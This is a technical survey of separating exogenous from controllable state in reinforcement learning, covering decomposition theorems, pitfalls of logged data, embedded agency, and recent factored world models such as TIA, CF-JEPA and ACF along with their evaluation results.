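The proof is by induction on the number of steps left. With one step left, R_w is the same for every action, so it can come out of the maximum. Suppose the value splits when h − 1 steps are left. The expectation in the Bellman equation is then E[V_w(w′;h−1)] + E[V_c(c′,w′;h−1)]. The next weather depends only on the current weather, so the first term is the same for every action and also comes out of the maximum. The remaining maximization is the Bellman equation for V_c. Since V_w doesn't depend on the policy, any policy that is optimal for the controllable problem is optimal for the whole problem.

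The controllable problem leaves out the solar income but keeps the weather in its state, because rain may make the floor slippery.

The proof doesn't use the independence of c′ and w′. If a gust of wind changed the weather and pushed the robot at the same time, the transition table would no longer split exactly, but the theorem would still hold as long as we computed the expectation of V_c from the joint probabilities of c′ and w′.

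The additive form also excludes no rewards, because R_w can be zero, although the theorem is then useless. An engineer needn't estimate R_w correctly, since moving any function of w from one term to the other leaves the optimal policies unchanged, though a poor estimate can slow learning.

Removing the exogenous reward helps because it is noise from the agent's point of view. Suppose that the solar income over a trial has a standard deviation of 10 and the income from boxes has a standard deviation of 1, and that they are unrelated. The variance of the total is 101 rather than 1, so the standard bound on the number of trials needed to evaluate a policy is about 100 times larger. In general, Dietterich and colleagues showed that removing the exogenous return B_w reduces this bound exactly when

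Var(B_w) > −2 Cov(B_w, B_c).

The condition fails when the exogenous reward tends to be high while the controllable reward is low. Their fluctuations then partly cancel, and removing one leaves the other with nothing to offset it.

### Finding the exogenous part

In many problems, nobody knows in advance which variables are exogenous, or each measured variable mixes both parts. Dietterich and colleagues search for the linear projection of the state that has the largest variance while keeping I(w′; c,a | w) below a threshold. They maximize the variance because an empty exogenous part would always meet this condition. They then fit a linear regression that predicts the reward from w, and train the agent on the residual.

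Conditional mutual information is hard to estimate, so they replaced it with partial correlation, which measures linear dependence after accounting for w. One of their two algorithms searches for the whole projection at once, starting from the largest number of dimensions. The other adds one direction at a time, which is faster but assumes that each exogenous variable depends only on itself and those already found. Two of the three researchers have since developed discovery algorithms and proved them correct for linear mixtures.

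They tested the method with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state. The most realistic test used five days of hourly data from a mobile phone network with 105 cells. The agent set the signal threshold at which a phone may switch to another frequency band. Its reward fell as the percentage of users with low bandwidth rose, and that percentage depends heavily on how many people are using their phones. With either algorithm, the agent converged in 165 steps. By then, ordinary Q-learning had achieved 73% of the same improvement, and it needed another 90 steps for the rest.

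A second test had one exogenous and one controllable variable, with rewards chosen to violate the covariance condition. The exogenous variance was 0.235, and the condition required it to exceed 0.388. As the theory predicts, an agent that received the true split learned more slowly than ordinary Q-learning. The agents that had to discover a split learned about as fast as ordinary Q-learning, apparently because they found further exogenous structure that the designers hadn't noticed. The third test mixed 15 exogenous and 15 controllable variables. Both algorithms learned clearly faster than ordinary Q-learning, and the one that searched for the whole projection at once also learned faster than the agent given the true split. In the second and third tests, no agent ran long enough to find the optimal policy, so these results only show how fast the agents learned early on.

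### Dependence in one direction

An exogenous part need not be independent of the controllable part. Suppose it rains half of the time, the weather stays the same from one hour to the next with probability 0.9, and a robot goes outside in any hour with probability ½. If the robot is outside in the rain, it is wet at the start of the next hour. The robot has no effect on the rain, but its wetness gives 0.17 bits of information about the current weather. A test for independence between robot and weather would therefore reject this split, even though it satisfies the definition exactly.

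The asymmetry also means that an engineer can build a weather model without including the robot, but a model of the robot needs the weather as an input. If the robot can't see the weather, it needs a joint belief about its own state and the weather, like the rover with a broken light meter.

*Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Exogenous Information* (2022) studies a stricter case, in which the exogenous part affects neither the controllable part nor the reward. A television in the background of a robot's camera image is an example. The agent can then drop the exogenous variables from its state. It can also drop them if their only effect is to add a separate term to the reward, like the solar income.

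Even one-way dependence can make learning much easier. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics* (Maran, Salaorni and Restelli, 2026) assumes that the agent knows how the controllable part responds and has to learn only the exogenous part. Regret is the total reward that the agent loses during learning compared with the best policy. For a general-purpose algorithm, the leading term of the regret bound grows with the square root of (exogenous states × controllable states × actions). For the paper's algorithm, it grows with the square root of the number of exogenous states alone, and the paper proves that no algorithm can avoid this dependence. With 100 controllable states and 4 actions, the leading term is 20 times smaller.

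The algorithm also doesn't need to explore, because the agent's actions don't affect the weather. Each observed change in the weather improves the forecast for every robot position. Part of the advantage comes from assuming that the dynamics of the agent's own part are already known, which is more realistic for a bank balance than for a robot's gripper.

Whether a variable is exogenous can depend on how it is measured. *Exploiting Exogenous Structure for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the example of a shop, where customer demand is exogenous and the stock is controllable. The shopkeeper can then use past demand to calculate what any other order would have earned. But if the shop records sales instead of demand, the split fails, because it can't sell more than it has in stock.

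Often the condition holds only approximately. Maran and colleagues treat share prices as exogenous for a small investor, although a large enough order moves the price. They note that this effect can be modeled in the reward, as in earlier work, without changing the price model. Their other main example is a reservoir, where the operator controls the outflow and nature supplies the net inflow. Net inflow includes evaporation, which depends on the water's surface area and hence on the water level. Net inflow is therefore exogenous only if the reservoir's walls are nearly vertical and evaporation is small compared with the flow from rivers.

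### Lossless for prediction, lossless for decisions

Leaving the solar income out of the warehouse robot's model loses information needed to predict the warehouse's earnings, but the robot can still rank its own options correctly without it.

A model that is lossless for decisions under one reward may not be lossless under another. Suppose a robot works indoors, where the weather affects neither its movements nor its reward. Its designers can delete the weather from its world model without reducing the reward it can earn. Later, they also put the robot in charge of a window. It earns 1 point per hour if the window is open in dry weather or closed in rain, and loses 1 point otherwise. If it rains half of the time, a robot that sees the weather can earn 1 point every hour, while one whose model omits the weather averages zero whatever it does. A model that was lossless for prediction would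 still include the weather, so the designers would only need to add the new reward.

Not every new reward causes this problem. If the owner adds a bonus for sunny days, the bonus depends only on the weather, so the robot can still ignore the weather when choosing what to do. The window is different because the best action depends on the weather.

The theorem also assumes that the agent maximizes an expected total. Suppose the warehouse has to earn at least 10 today to pay a bill, and the robot can choose between a safe job that pays 2 and a risky one that pays 0 or 3 with equal probability. The safe job has the higher average. But if the solar panels have earned 7, only the risky job can bring the total to 10, so the robot should take it. The best choice therefore depends on the solar income, even though the robot has no influence over it.

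### How logged data mislead

All these definitions concern mechanisms, whereas a log also reflects the policy that produced it. Suppose a signal light keeps its colour from one step to the next with probability 0.9, and the robot always puts its gripper on the left if the light is red and on the right if it is green. Nothing the robot does affects the light, but in the log the gripper's position and the light's colour share exactly one bit of information, and the robot's command gives 0.53 bits about the light's next colour.

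Conditioning on the current colour removes this last dependence, so the test I(w′; c,a | w) = 0 correctly identifies the light as exogenous. The log is still not enough to model the gripper. The command to go left occurs only when the light is red, so the data fit equally well with a gripper whose motion depends directly on the light and not on the commands.

The conditional test can also go wrong. Suppose a lamp has a button that switches it on if it is off and off if it is on, and the robot presses the button at every step. The lamp alternates between on and off, as it would on a timer. Because the action never varies, it gives no information about the lamp's next state, so the test wrongly classifies the lamp as exogenous. The opposite error occurs when the policy responds to something missing from the log. Suppose a robot reads a perfect forecast and stays in whenever rain is coming,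 but the log contains only the current weather. The robot's actions then predict the next weather and appear to cause it.

The table shows how many bits of information the action provides about the next state once the current state is known. The last row assumes that each day is equally likely to be wet or dry, regardless of the day before. The random actions come from tossing a fair coin.

| Variable | Policy in the log | Bits in the log | Bits with random actions | Correct label |
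|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal light | copies the colour | 0 | 0 | exogenous |
| Lamp | always presses | 0 | 1 | controllable |
| Weather | follows an unlogged forecast | 1 | 0 | exogenous |

If the robot chooses its actions at random, independently of everything that came before, the environment can't influence the action, so any dependence of the next state on the action must be an effect of the action. Random choice also ensures that every action occurs in every state the robot visits. The gripper and the light then share no information, and the log shows which of them responds to the commands. Dependence that comes from the world itself remains, as it should. In the rain example, the robot was already choosing at random whether to go outside, and the dependence was still there.

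Random actions can still miss effects that take a long sequence to produce. If a heavy box moves only after ten pushes in a row and the robot has four actions, a given run of ten steps moves it about once in a million attempts. Dietterich and colleagues leave open how best to explore to find the split. Some measures of dependence can also miss effects. Even with random presses, the lamp's next state is uncorrelated with the button, because a press turns it on as often as off. A test based on partial correlation would therefore misclassify the lamp as exogenous, even though the conditional mutual information is one bit.

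This error does more harm than a poor estimate of the exogenous reward. If the robot's owner rewards it for light, but the engineer wrongly treats the lamp as exogenous and subtracts everything the lamp predicts about the reward, the robot no longer gets any reward for switching the lamp on.

### An agent made of parts of its world

In the formula P(c′ | c, w, a), the action enters the world from outside. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, argue that real agents don't act from outside the world. They contrast Alexei, who plays a video game through a screen and a controller, with Emmy, who lives inside the environment she is trying to change. Emmy has no fixed input and output channels, is smaller than her environment, can reason about and alter herself, and is made of the same kinds of parts as everything else. Her choice of action is another fact about the environment. *Ethical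 Artificial Intelligence* (2014) credits Orseau and Ring with the label "Cartesian dualist" for the usual view that agents are separate from their environment, and adds that real agents depend on their environment for resources and can be damaged by it.

Moving the boundary between agent and environment answers much of this. A robot's battery, motors and processor are physical objects, and an engineer can include them in the controllable part. If heat from the processor warms the room, the room's temperature isn't exogenous, and randomly varying the processor's workload would reveal this. The theorems require only that the designer can vary the action independently, whatever the agent is made of.

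That reply is weaker when an agent is reasoning about the program that chooses its own actions. Demski and Garrabrant consider an agent that knows its own behaviour. If it is certain not to take action A, then P(A) = 0, and the probability of any outcome given A is 0/0, which is undefined. The lamp log has the same problem for outcomes given no press, since it contains no step without a press. An engineer can solve this by making the robot act at random, but an agent that is deliberating can't do so without replacing the decision it is trying to make.

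Copies of an agent raise a related difficulty. Suppose two identical robots in separate rooms run the same program on the same observations. Each robot's action then perfectly predicts the other's. If one robot starts tossing a private coin, the correlation disappears and the other robot counts as exogenous. But the robots then no longer reach the same decision by the same reasoning, which is what made the case puzzling. Demski and Garrabrant call such cases contentious and note that an agent might think it controls both copies or only one, depending on where the boundary around "yourself" lies.

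An agent smaller than its world also can't store the full exogenous state, and the forecast example showed that omitting a variable can make actions look like causes. For a warehouse robot with a fixed program, choosing the boundary well and experimenting carefully can deal with most of these problems. The objection is much more serious for agents that rewrite themselves or meet their own copies, because the MDP itself is then in doubt, not just one way of factoring it.

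### Separating the world from the task

Sebastián, Pfisterer and colleagues (2026), in *World-Task Factorization for Robot Learning*, propose that robot designers should make a different cut first. On one side they put the world, which includes the robot's joints and sensors and the geometry of its surroundings. On the other they put the task, such as which goal to pursue first and when to give way to a teammate. This division crosses the one between exogenous and controllable:

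| Item | Exogenous or controllable | World or task |
|---|---|---|
| Position of a wall | exogenous | world |
| Position of a box | controllable | world |
| Owner's order of priorities | exogenous | task |

The theoretical argument compares models by Bayesian evidence, which is the probability a model assigns to the data, averaged over all the parameter values it allows beforehand. A model with many unused possibilities scores poorly because it spreads its probability thinly. The world's parameters stay fixed when the task changes, so a designer can write them down once and leave only the task's parameters to be learned.

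Sebastián and colleagues express the split as P(world, task) = P(world) P(task | world), which is true of any two quantities, whether or not they are independent. Their argument depends on the claim that the world's parameters do not change with the task, and on the assumption that the designer can describe the world completely in advance. They say that the argument is not a general proof, and that this assumption may fail where a robot has to learn part of its world model.

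The system uses a graph of hand-specified physical relations to calculate how each motor command would affect the task's costs, and a small learned policy decides how much weight each effect gets. The three test tasks were a search by a flying robot and a ground robot, two arms handing an object around an obstacle, and a puzzle in which robots hold doors open for each other by standing on pressure plates. Neural networks that learned motor commands from scratch scored close to zero on all three. A policy trained to search for two to six targets lost only 5% of its performance when there were ten. On real hardware, without retraining, the system succeeded in all 16 searches, 9 of 10 handovers and 7 of 8 pressure-plate trials.

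These results strongly support building in knowledge of the world, but they are weaker evidence for this particular split between agent and environment. The competing networks had no such knowledge, and no competing model combined the same physical graph with a different division of the learned part.

Sebastián and colleagues also give an example where their division between agent and environment is unclear. The best grasp on a hammer depends on the hammer's shape and weight, and on whether the robot will drive a nail or hand the hammer to someone. Designers could assign the grasp to the agent's part or the environment's part, and they have no established method for choosing. In the gripper table's terms, the grasp belongs to neither part alone.

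The exogenous split identifies what an agent can ignore under a given reward, while the world-task split is for designers who expect the reward to change. The world-task split would have kept the weather in the world model used by the robot that later had to look after a window. It is harder to maintain in a learned world model because, as Sebastián and colleagues point out, such models mix physical regularities with task preferences. For example, a model trained on the log of the gripper that followed the signal light could encode the robot's habit as if it were a law of physics.

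## Do world models trained to make this separation achieve it?

Several recent world models represent the agent and its surroundings in separate parts of the latent state. Most control robots or game characters better than undivided models do when the camera image contains distractions. But their architectures enforce only some of the independence that an exact split requires, and their experiments do not directly test whether the split loses information.

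### Separating the task from the background

The earliest of these systems addressed a shortage of capacity. In *Learning Task Informed Abstractions*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2021) trained an early version of Dreamer to make a simulated cheetah run, using world models of half, normal and double size. Model size hardly mattered when the background was plain, but with a complex background all three models did much worse, and the larger ones did better than the smaller ones. This suggests that the background was taking up capacity needed for the cheetah.

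Task Informed Abstractions (TIA) trains two world models side by side. The task model learns to predict the reward. A small network is trained to predict the reward from the distractor model's latent state, while the distractor model is trained to make those predictions less accurate. The two models reconstruct each video frame together, but the agent learns its policy in the task model alone.

TIA's architecture gives the two parts separate dynamics, so neither can influence the other's next state. This is stricter than the exogenous split, which allows influence in one direction, as when rain makes the robot wet. It is looser in one respect, because the distractor part can depend on the agent's actions. Adversarial training against the small network only encourages the distractor part to be independent of the reward.

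Fu and colleagues checked that independence and found that the small network predicted the reward about as badly as always guessing the average. That alone would not prove the distractor part irrelevant. For the robot that looks after a window, if the window is open at random half of the time, the weather alone doesn't help predict the reward, yet the best action depends on the weather. But the task model predicted the reward well on its own, which makes such a case unlikely here. TIA also earned more reward than Dreamer when videos of driving cars played in the background.

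In the experiments with movable blocks, Fu and colleagues switched off collisions, though blocks could still cover each other in the image. They concede that the assumption of separate dynamics may be too strong, and expect a distractor that collides with the target to end up in the task model. That would keep the information but make the task model larger. The same would probably happen to a distractor that is correlated with the reward, since training against the opponent removes it from the distractor part.

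*Denoised MDPs* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2022) added controllability as a second criterion. According to *CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026), the method sorts information into four types, by whether the agent can control it and whether it is relevant to the reward, and keeps only what is both controllable and relevant. In the warehouse, it can safely drop the solar income, but not the weather once the robot has a window to look after. A later method, IFactor, therefore keeps everything relevant to the reward.

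### Four groups on top of a frozen model

CausalDreamer applies the same four types to an existing model with 350 million parameters that follows the design of Dreamer 4. A tokenizer compresses each frame into 4,096 numbers, and a dynamics model predicts the numbers for later frames. Jha and colleagues froze the tokenizer and added four small networks, each of which maps all 4,096 numbers to a group of 1,024. Two of the networks also take the agent's last action as input, and their outputs are the controllable groups. A reward predictor takes one controllable group and one exogenous group as input. The training loss has one term for reconstructing the original numbers from all four groups and another, with a tenth of the weight, for predicting the reward. Jha and colleagues then fine-tuned the dynamics model to predict the groups instead of the original numbers.

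Very little of this enforces independence. The exogenous groups don't receive the action, but they receive the frame, which shows where the action moved the arm. No loss penalizes them for storing the arm's position. At the start of training, the design even favours a solution in which each group is simply a quarter of the tokenizer's numbers. The reward term trains two of the groups to carry information about the reward, but doesn't remove that information from the other two.

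The dynamics model is not split. It can use every earlier group and the action when predicting any group, and its own reward predictor uses all four groups. A gripper pushing a cube therefore causes no special difficulty, but success at pushing does not show whether the groups would work separately.

Jha and colleagues tested planning on 20 tasks, with scores scaled so that random actions get 0 and an expert gets 1. As a control, they gave the original model the same amount of extra training without the groups:

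| Tasks | Original model | Extra training only | CausalDreamer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tasks seen in training | 0.175 | 0.167 | 0.199 |
| 6 altered versions of those tasks | 0.246 | – | 0.307 |
| 4 new environments | 0.028 | – | −0.055 |

The control suggests that extra training does not explain the gain on familiar tasks, but it covers only half as many trials. Jha and colleagues report no control for the altered tasks, where the gain was larger. CausalDreamer improved on the three tasks with a new background or object and did worse on the three with a new maze layout. They ran no significance tests.

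In a second experiment, Jha and colleagues rendered episodes of two tasks twice, with the same movements and rewards but different background colours, and measured where the latent state changed. In the tokenizer's numbers, 44% and 46% of the change fell in the half that corresponds to the reward-irrelevant groups. In CausalDreamer, 79% and 74% fell in those groups. Training had clearly moved much of the background information into them, but not all of it. Some of the remainder may be useful, because the reward predictor gets no description of the task and the background could help it identify which of the 200 training tasks is being shown.

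This measures information rather than reward, but only in one direction. Jha and colleagues did not test whether the reward-irrelevant groups are free of information about the reward, or whether the exogenous groups are free of the agent's influence. They acknowledge both gaps and suggest a penalty on mutual information as a next step. They also did not try a background correlated with the reward.

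### Separate dynamics for the controllable part

*CF-JEPA* (Byrd, Wright and Ha, 2026) goes further by splitting the dynamics as well as the latent state. It is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), so it predicts a vector summarizing the next frame rather than the frame's pixels. The vector is divided into a controllable part with 128 dimensions and an exogenous part with 64. One network predicts the next controllable part from the current one and the action. Another predicts the next exogenous part from only the current one. The robot plans using only the controllable part, searching for actions that bring this part close to the controllable part of a goal image.

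The architecture thus imposes P(c′|c,a) P(w′|w), where c is the controllable part and w the exogenous part. As in TIA, w cannot influence c′. The encoder, however, reads the whole image and could put anything in either part. Three losses encourage it to sort correctly:

- An inverse loss requires that the action can be worked out from two successive controllable parts.
- An adversarial loss penalizes the encoder if the action can be worked out from two successive exogenous parts.
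- A loss called SIGReg pushes the distribution of the whole vector towards a Gaussian with equal spread in every direction.

SIGReg is meant to prevent collapse, in which the encoder gives every image nearly the same vector, making prediction easy but useless. It does this by pushing the vectors towards an isotropic Gaussian. The coordinates of that Gaussian are independent, so the loss also pushes the exogenous and controllable parts towards independence. In real environments these parts may depend on each other, as when rain, which the robot can't control, makes the robot wet.

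Byrd and colleagues compared CF-JEPA with two undivided models, LeWM, which uses SIGReg but no inverse loss, and SMWM, which uses an inverse loss but no SIGReg. The distractors were two coloured rectangles moving along the edges of the image. The table gives success rates without and with them (the results without distractors for LeWM and SMWM come from those models' own papers):

| Task | LeWM | SMWM | CF-JEPA |
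|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher (move an arm to a target) | 0.86 → 0.07 | 0.66 → 0.10 | 0.61 → 0.48 |
| PushT (push a T-shaped block) | 0.96 → 0.01 | 0.83 → 0.86 | 0.78 → 0.87 |
| Cube (move a cube with a robot arm) | 0.74 → 0.42 | 0.84 → 0.84 | 0.81 → 0.85 |
| TwoRoom (walk to the other room) | 0.87 → 0.33 | 0.99 → 0.98 | 0.95 → 0.95 |

With two rectangles, CF-JEPA clearly outperforms SMWM only on Reacher. With more rectangles, it also does so on PushT and TwoRoom. On PushT with 64 rectangles, SMWM's success rate fell to 0.27, compared with 0.57 for CF-JEPA. On TwoRoom with 32, it fell to 0.46, compared with 0.82.

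Much of this advantage comes from avoiding collapse. On Reacher, Byrd and colleagues estimated how many dimensions of the latent vector each model effectively used. The distractors reduced the number from 48 to 2 for LeWM, from 4 to 1 for SMWM and from 42 to 13 for CF-JEPA. It is less clear that the split is responsible, because CF-JEPA is the only one of the three with both an inverse loss and SIGReg, and the comparison includes no undivided model with both.

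CF-JEPA unexpectedly did better on PushT with distractors than without, and this is the most informative result on whether the separation loses information. Byrd and colleagues suspect that SIGReg forces the encoder to fill the exogenous part with something. The plain PushT scene contains nothing exogenous, so the encoder may put information about the block there, where the planner ignores it. To check this, they tried to predict the block's position and angle from the controllable part. Training with distractors raised R², the share of the variation that the prediction explains, by 0.10 for position and 0.07 for angle. The model trained with distractors also scored 0.87 on the plain scene, so the gain came from training with distractors rather than from their presence during testing.

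PushT also depends on contact, and the inverse loss does little to keep the block's state in the controllable part. The pusher's movement reveals the action, so the controllable part can satisfy this loss without recording the block. Fu and colleagues described this weakness of inverse models in 2021, using the example of an arm pushing an object, where the arm is easier to capture than the object. If part of the block's state ends up in the exogenous part, the network that predicts that part can't predict the push, because it receives no information about the pusher or the action.

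If a distractor covered the arm, the image would depend on both at once, as the XOR sensor's reading does, and separate beliefs about them would lose information. In the main experiments, Byrd and colleagues placed the rectangles so that they never covered the task. They also note that a person working next to the robot would violate the assumption that the exogenous part does not affect the controllable part.

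### One latent variable for each effect

CausalDreamer and CF-JEPA group everything controllable together, so neither separates a gripper from the box it pushes. Action-Controllable Factorization (ACF) tries to give each controllable variable its own latent. *From Pixels to Factors* (Rodriguez-Sanchez, Allen and Konidaris, 2026) illustrates this with a desk lamp that has one switch for power and another for colour. Comparing what happens after pressing the power switch with what happens after doing nothing isolates the power, and the same comparison for the colour switch isolates the colour.

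Formally, ACF compares the probability of the next image x′ after action a with its probability after a₀, the action of doing nothing:

P(x′ | x, a) / P(x′ | x, a₀).

If the variables change independently of each other given the current state and action, both probabilities are products with one factor per variable. The factors for variables that action a does not affect are equal in both products and cancel, so the ratio depends only on the variables that a affects. ACF learns such ratios by training classifiers to distinguish the transitions that follow one action from those that follow others. Additional losses train ACF to recognize the true next state among wrong ones and to infer the action.

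The architecture imposes independence within a single step because the model predicts each latent variable's next value separately, given the whole current latent state and the action. Any variable can still influence any other at the next step. ACF encourages but does not guarantee the other requirement, that each action changes at most one latent variable. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues prove that the true controllable variables can be recovered if this requirement is met, and conjecture that competition between the classifiers causes the model to meet it. The evidence for the conjecture is modest. In an ablation on DoorKey, a small game with a key and a locked door, removing the classifier loss lowered the average recovery score from 0.57 to 0.51, with overlapping confidence intervals. Removing the loss for recognizing the next state lowered it to 0.20.

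The recovery score is the most careful measurement in this group of papers. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues train a network to predict each true variable from the latent variable matched to it, and compute R². True variables can predict each other, so they correct the score to

(R² − b) / (1 − b),

where b is the R² achieved by predicting the variable from all the other true variables. For example, if the taxi's position alone predicts the passenger's with an R² of 0.6, a latent variable with an R² of 0.8 gets only 0.5. This resembles conditioning on the shared part before looking for dependence. The correction prevents a latent variable that stores only the taxi's position from getting credit for the passenger.

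| Measure | Grid2D | FourRooms | Taxi | DoorKey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACF, matched variables (ideal 1) | 0.996 | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Best rival, matched variables (ideal 1) | 0.98 | 0.15 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| ACF, worst mismatch (ideal 0) | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.71 |

ACF recovers the variables almost perfectly on an empty grid, but less well as they become more entangled. On DoorKey, the worst latent variable carries most of the information about a factor assigned to a different latent variable. The scores there are low partly because they include the door's position, which the agent can't control and ACF isn't designed to isolate.

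Taxi is the case closest to the gripper and the box, since a passenger can move only by riding in the taxi. While the passenger is aboard, one action changes two positions, and the ratio no longer isolates one variable. Independence within a step can fail too. If each attempted move fails one time in ten, the taxi and its passenger either both move or both stay, so their next positions share 0.47 bits of information even given the current state and action. A model that predicts the two positions separately assigns an 18% probability to only one of them moving. Recording the passenger as "in the taxi", instead of by coordinates, would solve this, much as the grasp place did for the gripper.

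Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues also trained predictive models on the frozen latent variables for Taxi and used them for planning. Planning with the expert's hand-made variables earned the most reward, and planning with ACF's earned the second most. But ACF had only the third-lowest prediction error, behind GCL, a rival method that earned less reward. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues suggest that GCL may have lost information the task needed. A latent state can be easier to predict if it omits something hard to predict.

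### Agents that share an environment

With several agents, each agent is part of the others' surroundings. *MA-JEPA* (Kaplowitz, Obahor and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) gives an example from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, in which a team of game characters fights computer-controlled enemies. Whether an enemy survives the next step depends on which target the whole team attacks, so a model given only one agent's action can't predict the outcome.

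*Learning Disentangled Multi-Agent World Model for Decentralized Control* (Xue, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents the Disentangled Multi-Agent World Model (DMAWM), which puts these interactions in a separate module. Each agent has a module that processes only what that agent observes. A shared environment module generates imagined experience for training and learns to produce latent states divided by agent in the same way. After training, the agents act using only their own modules.

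So the architecture makes the processing independent, but not necessarily the latent states. Two characters who see the same enemy should have strongly associated latent states. Xue and colleagues want to remove correlations they describe as spurious, but an exact split would have to keep the real ones, most naturally in the environment module. Kaplowitz and colleagues explain that training this module aligns the distributions of imagined latent states with those that the agents infer from their own observations. If training aligns each agent's distribution separately, it can succeed for every agent while the model still imagines a battle in which one character sees a living enemy and its neighbour sees the same enemy dead.

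During play, each agent has to act without seeing what its teammates see, so the team can't hold a joint belief, whatever the world model looks like.

In tests by Kaplowitz and colleagues, DMAWM won between 75% and 99.5% of battles on seven of eight maps. On the eighth and hardest map, it averaged 50%, with a standard deviation of 45 percentage points across training runs. The three model-free methods (which learn without a world model) won no battles on the three hardest maps. These win rates show that policies learned in imagination still work when each agent acts on its own, but they don't measure how much of the association between agents the latent states preserve.

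### Modelling the interactions explicitly

*Learning Interactive World Model for Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (Feng, Lippe and Magliacane, 2025) describes the Factored Interactive Object-Centric World Model (FIOC-WM), which is designed to handle contact between objects. A pretrained vision network and a grouping step divide the image into objects. Each object has fixed properties, such as colour, and changing ones, such as position. At every step, the model infers a graph of which pairs of objects are interacting. An object's next state is the sum of its own motion and one term for each object currently interacting with it.

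This graph has the same role as the contact variable in the gripper table. That variable was too coarse on its own, a problem FIOC-WM avoids by also using the interacting objects' current states to make its predictions. Given those states, the action and the graph, it predicts each object's next state independently, so it has difficulty, as ACF does, with a random event that moves two objects together. Its formula also adds up pairwise effects, so it does not account for a heavy box that moves only when two grippers push at once.

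The architecture imposes this form of interaction, while losses encourage the fixed properties to stay constant and to differ between objects. The sparseness of the graph is an assumption about the world.

Besides task success, Feng and colleagues compared the inferred graphs with the true ones in a simple world of moving shapes. They found fewer errors than in graphs inferred from another model's attention weights. They also measured the perceptual difference between predicted and real images, where lower is better. On Libero, a set of household robot tasks, FIOC-WM scored 0.027, while DINO-WM, an undivided model built on similar vision features, scored 0.035. In a simulated kitchen, DINO-WM was slightly better (0.035 against 0.038). Splitting the scene into objects therefore did little harm to visible accuracy, at least on average.

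In a Libero ablation described as removing "interaction modeling", the model assumed that every object interacts with every other at all times, and success fell from 0.81 to 0.63. The drop shows the value of knowing when objects interact. That knowledge may have helped only with choosing actions, because the full system also uses the graph to set subgoals such as "arm touches kettle".

In another ablation, training the world model on random actions instead of a trained policy's actions reduced success to 0.64. Random actions are best for distinguishing the effects of actions from the policy's habits, but they rarely pick up a kettle, so the model can't learn about contacts that are missing from its data.

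### What good scores under distractors show

When a planner uses only the controllable part and still succeeds among distractors, that part usually contains enough for the task. This is evidence that the split loses no information in the fourth sense, the quality of decisions, under one reward. On the Cube task, however, Byrd and colleagues found that success stayed the same when they covered the whole scene or moved the camera so that the robot was out of view. The actions specify where the gripper should go, and a separate controller works out the joint movements, so the planner needs only the goal image. CF-JEPA's score of 0.85 on that task is therefore not evidence that its latent state tracks the robot.

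To correct for this, Byrd and colleagues added a task in which the model must infer the arm's position from the image, with 16 rectangles at the edges. CF-JEPA and SMWM had similar success rates when the cube had to come within 6 cm of the goal (83% and 79%), but the gap was wider at 2 cm (35% and 22%). A loose success threshold can therefore hide a loss of precision, as can a task that never requires precision.

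The distractors also make the problem easier than it looks. Moving rectangles, driving videos and recoloured floors are unrelated to the robot or its task, so the experimenters have built an almost exact split into the scene. The experiments test whether training finds that split, but not what training does when no exact split exists or when the exogenous part is associated with the agent's behaviour.

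In the log of the gripper that followed a signal light, the light's colour predicts the action perfectly, so CF-JEPA's adversarial loss would penalize the exogenous part for storing it. The colour would tend to end up in the controllable part, or in neither part, although the robot has no effect on it. Several of CF-JEPA's training sets come from expert or scripted policies that respond to the scene, but the rectangles were not among those policies' inputs. ACF's comparison is more robust in principle, because the next colour has the same probability whether the robot moves or does nothing, so that probability cancels. ACF would still need a log in which the robot sometimes moves and sometimes does nothing under each colour.

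A more direct test would compare predictions within the trained latent state. If adding the controllable part and the action improves a forecast of the next exogenous part from the current one, that part is not exogenous. Giving the current exogenous part to the network that predicts the controllable part would test the stronger assumption that CF-JEPA and TIA share. A third comparison would test whether the next controllable part helps predict the next exogenous part given the current state and action, as it would if a gust of wind moved both the robot and the clouds. None of these papers reports such comparisons. An exogenous part that stored nothing would pass all three tests, so a researcher would also have to check that the two parts together contain the information that an undivided latent state does.

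## Do networks factor their world model without being told to?

TIA, CF-JEPA and ACF use special architectures and losses to encourage models to form separate parts. Shai and colleagues asked whether an ordinary transformer, trained only to predict the next item in a sequence, separates the factors behind its data without that encouragement. Their small transformers did, and they did so early in training even when separate beliefs gave worse predictions. So a representation that looks factored doesn't prove that the data factor.

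Most language models are a kind of network called a transformer. A transformer reads a sequence of symbols, called tokens, and keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each position. Each layer of the network updates this list by adding to its numbers.

### Two ways to store a belief

Suppose a sequence depends on N hidden factors, and factor n has dₙ possible states. A network could store a joint belief, with a probability for every combination of states. The probabilities add up to 1, so a joint belief varies in

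d₁ × d₂ × … × d_N − 1

dimensions. The network could instead store a separate belief about each factor, in its own directions of the residual stream. This takes only

(d₁ − 1) + (d₂ − 1) + … + (d_N − 1)

dimensions. For 20 factors with three states each, the joint belief needs about 3.5 billion dimensions and the separate beliefs need 40.

Suppose the gripper is on the left with probability p and the box is on the left with probability q, independently. The joint belief then has the entries pq, p(1 − q), (1 − p)q and (1 − p)(1 − q). Adding the first two gives p, and adding the first and third gives q. The map from the joint belief to its parts is linear because it uses only addition. Shai and colleagues prove that this map loses no information when the joint belief is a product of its parts.

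Recovering the joint belief from p and q is not linear, because it multiplies p by q. It also works only when the joint belief is a product. If we take the same small probability from each of the two opposite-side entries and add it to each of the two same-side entries, p and q don't change. Many joint beliefs therefore share the same p and q, and only one of them is the product.

A transformer can multiply the factors' predictions in its last step. The output layer adds up a score for each token and exponentiates it, so if each factor contributes the logarithm of its predicted probability to that score, the probabilities multiply. The architecture therefore allows a factored representation, and also a joint one if the residual stream is wide enough.

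### Five hidden processes in one stream of tokens

To see which representation training produces, Shai and colleagues ran five hidden processes in parallel. Three of them have three hidden states each and emit one of three symbols at every step. The other two emit one of four symbols, and an ideal predictor needs a three-dimensional state for each, although this state is not a list of probabilities. Each of the 3³ × 4² = 432 combinations of symbols had its own token, and nothing in the token indicated which five symbols it stood for. A marker for the start of a sequence brought the total to 433 tokens.

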